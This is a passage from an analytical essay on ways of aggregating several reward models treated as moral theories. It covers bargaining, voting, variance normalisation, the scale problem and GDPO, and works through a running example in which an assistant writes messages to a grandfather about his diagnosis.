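| C: general advice only | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

B wins. But bargaining theory normally allows lotteries too, and then each gain is an average. If A has probability $a$ and B has the rest, the product is

$$(3 + 3a)(1 + 4a)(4 - 4a) = 12\,(1 - a^2)(1 + 4a).$$

This peaks at $a = 1/2$ with a value of 27, and giving C any probability lowers it. The solution therefore gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each. That is a compromise only on average, since half the users would receive a message that deceives their grandfather.

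A developer could train towards this solution by maximising the weighted sum of the logarithms of the average gains. At each step, a member's share of the influence is proportional to its weight divided by its current gain, so the less it has gained, the larger its share. For an equal mix of A and B, the shares are 21% for comfort, 32% for the user's wishes and 47% for honesty. With these shares, A and B both score about 3.5, while C scores 3.

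### Where the talks start

In a dispute between people, the disagreement point is what would happen without a deal. Moral theories don't negotiate, so someone has to choose a disagreement point for them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest three possibilities: each theory's lowest score, its average score when one theory is drawn at random to decide, or its score for some fixed default, such as doing nothing. The choice can determine the outcome, as it does in the grandfather example if C is the default.

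| Disagreement point | Best single response | Best outcome with lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's lowest score | B | 50% A, 50% B |
| Random draw of a member | None acceptable | 58% A, 42% B |
| General advice (C) | C | C |

In the second row, the scores for honesty and the user's wishes add up to 6 for every response, so neither member can improve on the random draw unless the other loses. The mixture shown is the best one that makes no member worse off. In the third row, the honesty member already has its favourite response, so it has no reason to accept anything else.

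Using the lowest scores as the disagreement point can let an option that nobody would choose change the result. Suppose the policy also writes an abusive message that all three members score at −10. The disagreement point falls and the products become 2,736 for A, 2,688 for B and 2,197 for C, so A now wins. The further the lowest scores fall, the closer the ranking gets to that of the mean rule. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's remedy is to take the lowest scores only after excluding any option that is worse than another for some theories and better for none. This removes the abusive message but not the meaningless reply, because the faulty honesty model scores that reply highest. B still wins if the developer has to pick a single response. If lotteries are allowed, the solution is to pick A with probability two thirds and the meaningless reply with probability one third. That is much better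 than the mean rule, which would pick the reply every time, and the reply's probability would stay at one third even if its honesty score rose from 1000 to a million.

With the lowest scores as the disagreement point, each member can also veto the single response it scores lowest, however small its weight, because a gain of 0 makes the whole product 0. B would win the choice among single responses even if honesty had a weight of only 0.01. But if another response scored slightly lower on honesty, at −2.1, A's gain would no longer be 0, and A would beat B by about 5.3 to 1.7.

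Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider resistance to fanaticism a possible but not guaranteed advantage of bargaining. A theory with 1% credence can still determine the outcome if the disagreement point is disastrous according to the likelier theory. Suppose the likelier theory assigns 100 to the option it ranks highest, 99.5 to the option the other theory ranks highest and 0 to the disagreement point. By its scoring, a failure to agree would lose 100 points while conceding would lose only half a point, so the bargain may settle on the other theory's option.

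Apart from the indifference between splitting a budget and tossing a coin, their main complaint is that the result of bargaining depends on how one divides up decisions. Suppose Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between a utilitarian theory that cares most about the donation and a common-sense theory that cares most about the killing. If she bargains over all four combinations, she lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories. If she bargains over each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each, which scores 0 on average on both theories. A developer similarly has to choose whether to apply a rule to one prompt at a time or to many together.

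In their 2019 working paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to a version of expected choiceworthiness that first rescales the theories' scores to have equal spread. In the version published in 2024, they called the matter an open question.

### A market for moral theories

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) proposes a different disagreement point in response. In its Moral Marketplace Theory, each moral theory gets a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in it. If no deal is worth making, each theory's representative spends that share as the theory recommends. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a theory that favours deworming and 40% in one that favours soup kitchens, and that on each theory the favoured charity is five times as good per dollar as the other. Maximising expected choiceworthiness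 sends all the money to deworming, while the marketplace splits it 60 to 40.

Deals matter when the theories would undo each other's work. In another case, Jane is evenly split between total utilitarianism, which wants more happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that it is wrong to create people. Funding both a fertility programme and a contraception programme would achieve nothing on balance. If $f$, $c$ and $m$ are the shares going to fertility, contraception and malaria nets, the two theories value the result at

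$$10f - 10c + 3m \qquad \text{and} \qquad -10f + 10c + 3m.$$

An even split between the first two programmes is worth 0 to both representatives, and spending everything on nets is worth 3 to both, so they agree on nets. Averaging gives the same answer here, but the two rules give different answers if Jane's credences are 70% and 30%. The average is then $4f - 4c + 3m$, so expected choiceworthiness puts everything into fertility. With the 70–30 split as the disagreement point, the bargaining solution puts about 34% into fertility and 66% into nets.

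A developer can't divide a single response between theories like a budget. For such choices, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory's representative a chance of being drawn to decide, and let the representatives make deals before the draw. In their example, ten giraffes and twenty canaries are trapped in separate shafts of a flooding mine. On one theory, all the animals count equally, and on the other, a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. Without a deal, a coin toss would decide which shaft to block. The toss is worth 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Leaving both shafts open would save some of each group and is worth 16 and 8, so both representatives agree to it.

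When no deal is possible, the lottery can give alarming results. Someone with 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley would have a 10% chance of pushing him. The three co-authors disagree about whether that is acceptable, so they also offer a version that selects the most likely outcome after any deals. In reply to the case of Jenny, they say that a person's options are the plans that person can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily consider all four combinations, so on their view she should let the two die and fund work on extinction risk.

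### Medians and rankings

A developer can also discard some or all of the information about how large the scores are. The median uses only each response's middle score and picks A in the grandfather example. A majority vote on each pair of responses also picks A, which beats both B and C by two to one.

The Borda count gives a response one point each time a member ranks another response below it, so A gets four points, B three and C two. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed this method for moral theories that only rank options, as Ecoffet and Lehman note. A member with extreme scores gets no extra influence, but the result depends on which other responses are present. If the policy writes two more messages that are slightly worse versions of B, B beats A by nine points to eight. In best-of-n, the number of similar drafts among the samples could therefore determine the winner.

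### Voting agents in a trolley world

Ecoffet and Lehman were the first to build and test such methods in reinforcement learning. They compared two ways of achieving what they call proportional say, the principle that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of its numbers.

In Nash voting, a separate learning agent represents each theory and gets an equal budget of votes. At every step, each agent can spend votes for or against each action, and the system takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. Each agent learns to vote in the way that best serves its theory over the whole episode. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. It does not use the Nash bargaining formula.

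In variance voting, strategy plays no part. The system estimates the value $Q_i(s,a)$ that theory $i$ assigns to taking action $a$ in situation $s$, including later consequences. It then takes the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\mu_i(s)$ is the theory's average over the available actions. The scale $\sigma_i$ is the square root of the variance across actions, averaged over situations. This is a weighted mean of rescaled scores, and the general case for such rescaling is a separate matter.

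In their grid worlds, the trolley moves one square to the right at each step and will hit $X$ people, with $X$ between 1 and 10, unless the agent stands on a switch that diverts it towards one bystander. They score every outcome under utilitarianism by the number of people harmed. Under deontology, they score diverting the trolley at −1 and doing nothing at 0.

Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence always won, whether two people were at risk or ten, because both agents had only one decision to vote on and so spent their whole budgets on it. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the agents didn't know how many people the second would involve, they learned to save votes if the stakes in the first were low.

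Variance voting took the stakes into account from the start, because $\sigma_i$ is an average over situations, whereas Takeshita and colleagues rescaled each choice separately. A simplified calculation treats the trolley problem as one choice between two outcomes and spreads $X$ evenly from 1 to 10. Diverting the trolley then requires more than 72% credence in utilitarianism when three people are at risk, but only 37% when ten are.

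A second grid offered a middle option.

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Apart from small artefacts, Nash voting never led to the diversion, because whichever theory had slightly more credence could impose its first choice. The diversion sometimes won when each agent trained without knowing which theory it would face. Variance voting selected it whenever the credences were fairly close. In this respect strategic voting worked against compromise, which bargaining is supposed to encourage, because the agents could outvote each other but could not make deals.

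The third grid added a "doomsday" action to the original problem, which utilitarianism scored at −300 and deontology at −10. Neither theory would ever recommend it. Adding it did not affect Nash voting, but under variance voting it changed many decisions from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, because it increased the variance of the utilitarian scores much more than that of the deontological ones. In the simplified calculation with ten people at risk, the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley rises from 37% to 78%.

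Ecoffet and Lehman connect this result to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which implies that a deterministic voting system can't both satisfy the Pareto condition and ignore irrelevant options unless one voter dictates every outcome. Variance voting satisfies the Pareto condition, but they suspect, though they don't prove, that Nash voting does not.

Another grid tested decisions made in sequence: the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the large man. The developers first trained each theory's values by Q-learning, a standard method that values an action as if the theory's best action will follow it. The agent often lied and then did not push him, an outcome that is bad under deontology because of the lie and no better under utilitarianism than doing nothing. This happened because the utilitarian value of lying was calculated as if utilitarianism would also control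 the next step. Variance voting largely avoided this mistake when the values were calculated using the action that the combined system would actually take next.

These experiments illustrate how the rules work but provide little evidence of how well they would work in a chatbot. Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the moral scores by hand and ran each experiment once. Nash voting often failed to stabilize, and for unstable runs they showed the stage of training they judged closest to an equilibrium.

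They also kept each theory's credence the same for every action in a decision. Szabo and Modgil question this, since a consequentialist evaluation is only as good as the agent's predictions. They show that letting credences depend on context can violate a weak form of the Pareto condition, which they compare to Simpson's paradox, where combining averages from different groups can reverse a comparison. For example, a consequentialist theory might score two actions at 10 and 9, and another theory might score them at 2 and 1, so both prefer the first action. If the consequentialist theory has a weight of 0.2 for the first action, because its effects are hard to predict, and 0.8 for the second, and the other theory has the remaining weight, the averages are 3.6 and 7.4, so the second action scores higher.

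### Delegates that rewrite each other's answers

An aggregation rule can only choose among the responses it receives. If the policy had written only A and C, no formula could have selected B, but a delegate in a parliament could have proposed it. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler try to add this proposal step with a system of language models called an Automated Parliament. Each delegate consists of three models. A generator writes an answer that fits the delegate's moral theory, a modifier rewrites the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores answers from 0 to 1. Every answer passes through all the other delegates' modifiers in turn. The system then adds up the evaluators' scores, weighted by credence, and returns the answer with the highest total.

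The final step is therefore the mean rule with bounded scores. A compromise could come instead from the rewriting. A delegate for honesty might take A, remove the false statements and arrive at something like B. To encourage this, the proposed training would reward a modifier for satisfying its own theory and for raising the total score. A winning answer would earn a bonus only if it also scores highly enough under the modifier's own theory. Ouwerx and colleagues warn that a modifier might add a sentence that contradicts the rest of the answer, or declare the previous answer immoral and replace it with its own.

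They have tested only the evaluators, not the rewriting. They gave three chatbots 40 scored examples and asked them to score 20 more answers separately for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The total squared error was between 3.0 and 3.8, compared with 4.6 to 12.2 when chatbots gave each answer one overall score. We learn little about parliaments from this comparison, because the chatbots that gave a single score had seen no examples and had to match three different targets with one number.

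Ordinary reinforcement learning also produces some new options, because the policy keeps trying new responses. But training reinforces whatever raises the combined score, and under the mean rule that may be a more persuasive version of A.

### What depends on the deals

A formula such as the Nash product gives the result of a negotiation without modelling the negotiation, so it leaves out who may make a deal with whom. Suppose that each of the three members in the grandfather example has eight delegates, who believe that a lottery will follow the vote. The table shows the average scores the delegates would calculate under three sets of rules.

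| Deals allowed | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C | Comfort | User's wishes | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **16** | 0 | 8 | 7.00 | 6.33 | −0.33 |
| Only if no group loses | **14** | 10 | 0 | 7.75 | 6.33 | −0.33 |
| Between comfort and honesty alone | 11 | **13** | 0 | 7.38 | 5.83 | 0.17 |

The last row assumes that the comfort and honesty delegates choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains (the Nash product). Both groups expect to do better than they would without a deal, at the expense of the user's wishes, and B wins the vote. If every deal needs the consent of all three groups, A wins.

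The deal also depends on the delegates' false belief about the lottery. The comfort delegates accept the deal because they expect their average score to rise from 7 to 7.38. But the parliament adopts B, which scores 6 on comfort, when without the deal it would have adopted A, which scores 9. If the comfort delegates had known this, they would have had no reason to bargain.

The delegates for the user's wishes already vote for A, so they have no better offer with which to win back the comfort delegates. They could only threaten to vote for C, which both groups like least. A forum discussion, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, quotes the model's proposers as wanting to forbid this kind of blackmail but having no full definition of it. They also had no rule for setting the agenda. A developer automating a parliament would have to supply both, and decide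 whether delegates could trade votes across prompts.

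## Whether the members' scores share a scale

An average of scores from different theories makes sense only if a point under one theory is worth the same as a point under another. Makins describes a lottery winner who could give the money to a malaria charity or to relatives. Under an impartial theory, with 40% credence, the charity scores 1,000 and the relatives 10. Under a theory that puts family first, with 60% credence, the charity scores 40 and the relatives 60. The average weighted by credence, called expected choiceworthiness, is 424 for the charity and 40 for the relatives. Dividing both of the impartial theory's scores by 100 would leave its preference for the charity and its reasons unchanged, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between the two sets of scores. But the averages would then be 28 for the charity and 36 for the relatives, so the relatives should get the money.

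Makins calls this the Scale Problem. A second problem, the Reference Problem, is that two theories may be about different quantities, such as welfare and rights, in which case no conversion rate between them exists.

### Units and zeros

Many theories' scores have no fixed unit or zero, just as the same temperatures can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Multiplying all of such a theory's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the theory. Two theories share a unit if we can compare differences across them, for example by judging that A's lead over B on comfort is larger than B's lead over A on honesty. If they also share a zero, we can compare levels, for example by judging that A does worse on honesty than on comfort.

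A shared unit is hard to find even for closely related theories. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, using the square root of a person's years of life as the prioritarian measure. In their example, Annie and Betty will each live nine more years if they get a drug. Both theories imply that saving the two of them is twice as good as saving one, but if we set the value of saving one equal on both theories, the conversion rate depends on the women's ages. If they are 16, saving one is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian point equals 9 utilitarian points. If they are 64, the prioritarian value is only about 0.54, and the rate is nearly 17 to 1.

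### What each rule needs

Economists met this problem first, when they tried to combine different people's preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen took Arrow's theorem to show that rankings alone don't provide enough information for a satisfactory social choice. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, also see richer information as the most promising way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Sen had devised a framework in which a planner turns people's utility functions into a single ranking. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1976), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, used it to compare five sets of axioms that differ mainly in what the planner knows.

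This suggests a test for aggregation rules: change the scores in every way that leaves their meaning alone, and see whether the ranking of responses survives. Suppose the members share a unit but not a zero. We may then multiply everyone's scores by the same positive number $a$ and add a separate constant $b_i$ for each member. The weighted sum becomes

$$\sum_i w_i\,(a R_i + b_i) \;=\; a\sum_i w_i R_i \;+\; \sum_i w_i b_i .$$

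The last term is the same for every response, so it doesn't change the ranking. If the scores are combined by taking their minimum, however, adding a constant to one member's scores can change the ranking, because it can change which member gives the lowest score.

| Rule | Needs a shared unit | Needs a shared zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | No |
| Worst case, median | Yes | Yes |
| Variance penalty, entropic rule | Yes | Yes |
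| Nash product, if the disagreement point moves with the scores | No | No |
| Borda count, majority vote, best-of-n with a randomly drawn member | No | No |

Letting any one member veto a response requires a meaningful pass mark for each member, but the members' scores need not be comparable. The worst-case rule, which ranks responses by their lowest score from any member, is in one respect less demanding than the table suggests. Applying the same increasing function to every member's scores leaves this ranking unchanged, but it can change the ranking by mean score.

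In the grandfather example, multiplying only the honesty scores by $k$ can change which message the mean picks. If $k$ is below 1.75, it picks A, the deceptive message. Between 1.75 and 4 it picks B, the message that leaves out the diagnosis, and above 4 it picks C, the general advice. Whether the mean picks the deceptive message therefore depends on how many points of comfort one point of honesty is worth.

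When MacAskill and colleagues call two theories comparable in their book, they always mean that the theories share a unit, and they don't discuss shared zeros. Their defence of comparing theories therefore supports summing across theories, but anyone who wants to take a minimum across them has to argue separately for a shared zero.

### The free constant in pairwise training

Reward models trained on pairwise choices have the same gap, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only score differences. A member can add a separate constant for each prompt without changing its predictions:

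$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $C(x)$ the constant, which can differ across prompts and members. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that if members have different constants, the median and minimum of their scores are "meaningless".

Suppose the honesty model had happened to settle 10 points higher on the grandfather's prompt.

| Response | Comfort | User's wishes | Honesty + 10 | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus 0.25 × variance |
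|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hides the diagnosis | 9 | 8 | 8 | **8.33** | **8** | **8.28** |
| B: omits it, says nothing false | 6 | 4 | 12 | 7.33 | 4 | 4.44 |
| C: general advice only | 3 | 3 | 13 | 6.33 | 3 | 0.78 |

The mean still picks A, by the same margins as before. The worst-case rule has switched from C to A, and the variance penalty and the entropic rule with $\beta = 4$ have both switched from B to A. The cautious rules now all choose the deceptive message, and checking against raters' choices could not reveal that anything had changed.

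Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant by adding a term to the training loss. For a pair in which the raters chose the response with score $r^+$ over the one with score $r^-$, the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-) \;+\; \eta\,(r^+ + r^-)^2$$

with $\eta$ a small positive number. Scores of 12 and 10 and scores of 1 and −1 both predict that 88% of raters will choose the better response, but the added term is $484\eta$ for one pair and 0 for the other. Training therefore pulls each pair towards being centred on zero.

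A score of zero then means that a response is average among those in the training pairs for that prompt. If A, B and C were those responses and each pairing came up equally often, the average scores would be 6 for comfort, 5 for the user's wishes and 1 for honesty. Subtracting these averages leaves A with scores of 3, 3 and −3, B with 0, −1 and 1, and C with −3, −2 and 2. Their lowest scores are −3, −1 and −3, so the worst-case rule now picks B. The rule has picked C, A and B under three settings of the constant, although the pairwise preferences stayed the same.

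Centring the scores is sound for members that differ only in random seed, because they learned from the same pairs and the average response is the same reference point for all of them. It's more doubtful when members score different values. Taking the minimum of the centred scores then means judging a response by the quality on which it falls furthest below the usual standard, which depends on the training data. If most of the training responses were evasive or false, a mildly dishonest message would get a positive centred honesty score.

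A developer can also remove the constant $C(x)$ by subtracting each member's score for one fixed reference response to the same prompt. The log-sigmoid sum of Wang, Nagpal and colleagues does this if its reference scores come from an actual response. The developer then has to make a moral judgement about which response is about equally acceptable on every quality, but that judgement is at least explicit.

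Some reward models learn from labels on single responses, such as whether a summary is factual. Eisenstein and colleagues note that these models have no free constant and that developers can combine them without adjustment. This is true as far as training goes, but a toxicity score of 0 and a factuality score of 0 need not be equally bad.

### What a point measures

Pairwise-trained scores do have a unit. Rearranging the Bradley-Terry formula gives

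$$r_1 - r_2 = \log\frac{P}{1-P},$$

where $P$ is the share of raters who would choose the better-scoring response. A gap of one point is one unit of log-odds, whichever quality the raters were judging. So it would be wrong to object that points from an honesty model and a comfort model have nothing in common. What they have in common is how predictable the raters' choices are.

The gap between two answers' scores is a poor guide to how much is at stake. If 99% of raters prefer a message without a spelling mistake to the same message with one, the gap is 4.6 points. If only 60% prefer an answer that mentions a dangerous drug interaction to a smoother one that doesn't, because many miss the omission, the gap is 0.4. In a sum of the two scores, the spelling counts for more than ten times as much as the warning.

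Careless raters have a similar effect. If a fifth of the people comparing the two spellings had clicked at random, the share choosing the correct one would have been 89%, and the gap would have shrunk from 4.6 to 2.1. A member therefore has less influence on the mean if its raters were distracted. Averaging is safe when members differ only in random seed, because they all learned from the same raters. But a developer who adds honesty scores to comfort scores lets the consistency of two groups of raters determine the conversion rate $k$.

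### Equal say

One response to the lack of a common unit is to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence. Ted Lockhart, an early writer on moral uncertainty, proposed scaling theories so that their best options all get the same score, and so do their worst. MacAskill and colleagues report that the philosopher Andrew Sepielli finds this arbitrary, since one could instead match, say, the best option and the average one. Sen had earlier raised much the same doubt about scoring each person's worst alternative at 0 and best at 1.

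They add a case in which Lockhart's rule goes badly wrong. Sophie has 99% credence in a bounded form of utilitarianism on which nothing is worse than forcing 10 billion people into lives of agony. She has 1% credence in an absolutist view on which almost every act is either fine or forbidden. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying. Lockhart's rule matches the extremes of the two theories, which makes the lie as bad under absolutism as those 10 billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism. Under the rule she must not lie, and this would hold even if her credence in absolutism were one in 100 million.

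MacAskill and colleagues propose matching the spread of the scores instead, in a chapter based on work by Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord. Variance voting, which Ecoffet and Lehman tested, uses this idea. It subtracts a theory's average score over the options from each score, then divides by the standard deviation. A theory that puts nearly every option at one extreme or the other has a large standard deviation for its range, so the division shrinks its scores, and Sophie's absolutist view loses much of its influence.

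They support the choice with two arguments from an unpublished paper by Cotton-Barratt. One is geometric. A theory that gives every option the same score never affects a decision. We can treat a theory's scores for $n$ options as a point in $n$-dimensional space and measure its influence by how far it lies from the nearest of these indifferent theories. The nearest one gives every option the theory's average score, so the distance is

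$$\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{n} (r_j - \bar r)^2} = \sqrt{n}\,\sigma ,$$

and equal distances mean equal standard deviations. The other argument adapts the idea of voting power. Start from complete uncertainty about how someone's credence is divided, and add a sliver of credence to one theory. The decision will then turn out somewhat better by that theory's own lights. Dividing by the standard deviation is the only scaling that makes this improvement the same for every theory.

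Both arguments assume that we want equal influence. MacAskill and colleagues want it only for theories that can't be compared, where there is no fact about which one has more at stake. They would use a shared unit if the theories had one.

### The same formula in training

In *GDPO*, Liu and colleagues arrived at nearly the same formula for engineering reasons. GRPO standardises each response's total reward within the group of responses to the same prompt. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes a response more or less likely. GDPO standardises each reward before adding:

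$$A^{(j)} = \sum_{k} w_k\,\frac{r_k^{(j)} - \operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $j$ is the response, $k$ the reward and $w_k$ its weight, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. The last step standardises these sums across all the prompts in a batch. It doesn't change how responses to the same prompt compare, but without it some runs failed to converge.

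Liu and colleagues were worried about lost information. Take two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. One response might earn both rewards and the other neither, or it might earn only one reward and the other neither. GRPO gives advantages of 0.71 and −0.71 either way. GDPO gives 1.41 and −1.41 when the lead is on both rewards, so training pushes harder. It can't rescue every case, though. If one reward passes exactly the responses that the other fails, the standardised rewards cancel, and with equal weights the policy learns nothing from the group. (An example with three responses in the paper implies otherwise, but the sums come to zero.)

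The clearest results come from training models to call software tools. The models received a reward of 0 or 1 for the correctness of the format and a reward between −3 and 3 for the correctness of the calls. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Same model, GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
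| Same model, GDPO | **32.8%** | **80.7%** |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| Same model, GDPO | **40.9%** | **82.2%** |

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO in mathematics, with separate rewards for correctness and length, on three models and five benchmarks. GDPO produced fewer over-long responses in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and tied in one. In coding, with three rewards, GDPO matched GRPO on the share of tests passed, and its programs had fewer bugs and were less often over-long on all four benchmarks.

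So standardising each reward separately seems to be good engineering when a developer wants progress on every reward at once. But that doesn't settle whether every value deserves equal influence on every prompt, and dividing by the standard deviation has effects that a moral theorist might not welcome. If only one of 16 responses earns a reward, its advantage on that reward is 3.75, almost four times the 0.97 that each successful response gets when eight earn it. The division also gives 16 honest replies with honesty scores between 5.00 and 5.02 the same spread as 16 replies that range from honest to fraudulent. Among the honest replies, a trivial difference in honesty could then outweigh a large difference in the comfort model's scores.

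MacAskill and colleagues can accept this sort of result because, on their view, incomparable theories have no relative stakes to lose. A developer has less justification for accepting it, because a gap of a given size in one member's scores means the same thing on different prompts, at least as a prediction about raters. The gaps therefore show on which prompts the choice of response matters more, by that member's scores. Standardising prompt by prompt discards this information.

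### A reply nobody wants

Standardised scores also depend on which responses are in the group. When the group contains only A, B and C, A has the highest standardised mean. Suppose the policy also writes a fourth reply, D, which insults the grandfather and gets his illness wrong. It scores −50 for comfort, −30 for the user's wishes and −3 for honesty, so every member ranks it last.

| Response | Standardised mean without D | Standardised mean with D |
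|---|---|---|
| A | **0.41** | 0.23 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| C | −0.41 | **0.69** |
| D | – | −1.54 |

C wins, although the members' scores for A, B and C have not changed. D scores so low on comfort that it raises the standard deviation of the comfort scores from 2.4 to 24.3. On honesty it scores only slightly below A, and the standard deviation rises from 2.2 to 2.5. Without D, a point of honesty counted as much as 1.1 points of comfort, and with D it counts as much as 9.5. The doomsday action in Ecoffet and Lehman's trolley world worked the same way. Adding D does not change how the ordinary mean or GRPO ranks the other three.

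MacAskill and colleagues admit that their method violates Contraction Consistency, the principle that removing options nobody would have chosen should leave the best option unchanged. They give an example using the Borda count. Jason has 30% credence in a view that ranks three job candidates A, B, C, 30% in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% in one that ranks them C, A, B. The Borda count selects C, but if A withdraws, B beats C by 60% to 40%. MacAskill and colleagues are unsure how serious such violations are. The violations might expose a person to a series of trades that leaves them worse off, or invite tactical voting. But MacAskill and colleagues doubt the argument about trades, and tactical voting can't occur here because moral theories aren't agents.

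Neither reply solves the problem of instability in training. Suppose the developer weights each response by the policy's probability of writing it, and A, B and C are equally likely. If D has a probability of 25%, C wins. If D has a probability of 1%, B wins, and once the policy stops writing D, A wins. Training normally makes responses like D rarer, so the target would drift from general advice towards the deceptive message as the policy improved.

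Weighting by probability does solve a related problem. Splitting an option into two near-copies changes the standard deviation, which may change the winner. MacAskill and colleagues therefore give each option a size, called its measure, and divide the original's measure between the copies. Philosophers have no clear source for these measures, but a policy provides them automatically, because two phrasings of the same message share the probability that one phrasing would have had.

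A simple way to prevent the drift is to calculate each member's standard deviation once, over a large fixed collection of prompts and responses, and use it for every prompt. MacAskill and colleagues call the equivalent approach "broad", since it covers all conceivable options, and they tentatively prefer a "narrow" version that covers only the options at hand. One of their main reasons is that nobody can survey all conceivable options. This objection is weak here because a developer can survey 100,000 responses in an afternoon. With fixed standard deviations, D could no longer affect the choice among the other responses, and a member whose scores vary little on a prompt would have little influence there. Someone would still have to choose the collection. If it contained many replies like D, honesty would count for more, but the increase would be consistent across prompts.

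### Fixed sums and a single judge

Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, proposes giving every theory the same total to distribute. If $c_x$ is a theory's score for option $x$, none of its scores is negative and the total is $s$, the option gets

$$C_x = c_x \cdot \frac{s}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

No theory can give an option more than $s$ points, which rules out fanaticism, but the stakes can still differ between theories. Leicht's example is a choice between a world of a trillion people with a welfare of 100 each and a world of 100 people with a welfare of 101 each. With $s = 100$, total utilitarianism gives the two worlds 99.99 and 0.01 points, while average utilitarianism gives them 49.75 and 50.25. The larger world is therefore chosen unless credence in total utilitarianism is very small.

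The division makes sense only if the scores have a real zero. Leicht regards theories without one as a rare, hypothetical case and would allow any valid set of numbers for them, but pairwise-trained reward models have no real zero. In the grandfather example, the honesty scores must be raised by at least 2 to avoid a negative number. B wins by 104.4 points to A's 103.3 if they are raised by 2, but A wins by 127.6 to B's 96.4 if they are raised by 10. Setting every member's lowest score to 0 avoids this arbitrary choice and makes A win, but adding D then makes C win, as it did under standardisation.

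Leicht also answers an objection from MacAskill and colleagues about amplified theories, which agree with another theory but hold that more is at stake. For example, a developer might train a strict honesty model whose scores are exactly double those of the original honesty model. Fixing the sum of each model's scores would erase the doubling, as would dividing the scores by their standard deviation. Leicht treats the amplified theory as the original plus an additional consideration with its own credence. The developer would therefore express the strictness through the weights given to the reward models.

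Makins proposes asking how much a person would want an option if a theory were true, instead of using the theories' own numbers. The lottery winner's answers under the impartial theory and the family-first theory both describe the strength of one person's desires, so they share a scale. Theories that supply no numbers, such as the Ten Commandments, can also be included. A theory on which the stakes are enormous dominates only if the person, supposing it true, would have correspondingly strong desires.

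The philosopher Richard Bradley argues that comparing desires across suppositions is confused, because a supposition is a standpoint from which we evaluate things and not part of what we evaluate. Makins replies that we compare beliefs across suppositions without difficulty. For example, we can ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive skin test. Comparing desires in this way may be hard, but that doesn't make it meaningless.

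For a developer, this means getting the conversion rate from people instead of from the reward models. The developer could ask a panel how much comfort they would give up to avoid the false statements in A, supposing that honesty matters as much as its defenders think. A would have the higher mean if the panel's answer came to 1.5 points of comfort per point of honesty, and B would if it came to 2. Makins puts no limits on what a rational person may want here, so two panels could rationally give different answers, and whoever picks the panel would have a large say in whether the model deceives the grandfather.

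## What the members disagree about: error, values or people

Even reward models that share a scale may not disagree about anything moral. Coste, Eisenstein and their colleagues built ensembles from models that learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds. The models in such an ensemble all estimate what the raters would choose, so if their scores differ, some of them are wrong. A utilitarian and a Kantian, by contrast, can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what to do. This difference is the most serious objection to treating reward models as moral theories, because a rule for settling moral conflicts doesn't apply when the models disagree only through error.

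Seed ensembles can also miss a real moral conflict. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A, the message that deceives the grandfather, to B, which leaves out the diagnosis, and the other 30% prefer B on principle. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this split into a reward gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. With enough data every seed learns that gap, so the models' outputs barely differ and a variance penalty has almost no effect. The formula can't distinguish a principled minority from careless raters, because the gap would be the same if 60% of raters had clicked at random and all the others had preferred A.

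### Three readings of one low score

Response A has scores of 9, 8 and −2. If all three models are estimating overall quality, at least one has made a mistake. Suppose each model independently has a 10% chance of overrating a bad response and a 10% chance of underrating a good one. Two high scores and one low score are then nine times as likely for a good response as for a bad one. If good and bad responses are equally common, A is probably good and the −2 is the mistake. But training pushes a policy toward high scores, so the policy may produce many bad responses that the models overrate. If the bad responses it tries outnumber the good ones by 20 to 1, the chance that A is good drops to 31%. In that case the two high scores are probably wrong, and the developer should mark A down. The developer can check by asking more people to rate A.

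If the models score comfort, the user's wishes and honesty, all three scores can be correct, and more ratings won't remove the −2. The developer has to decide how much honesty matters, and A, B or C (the general advice) can win depending on that decision.

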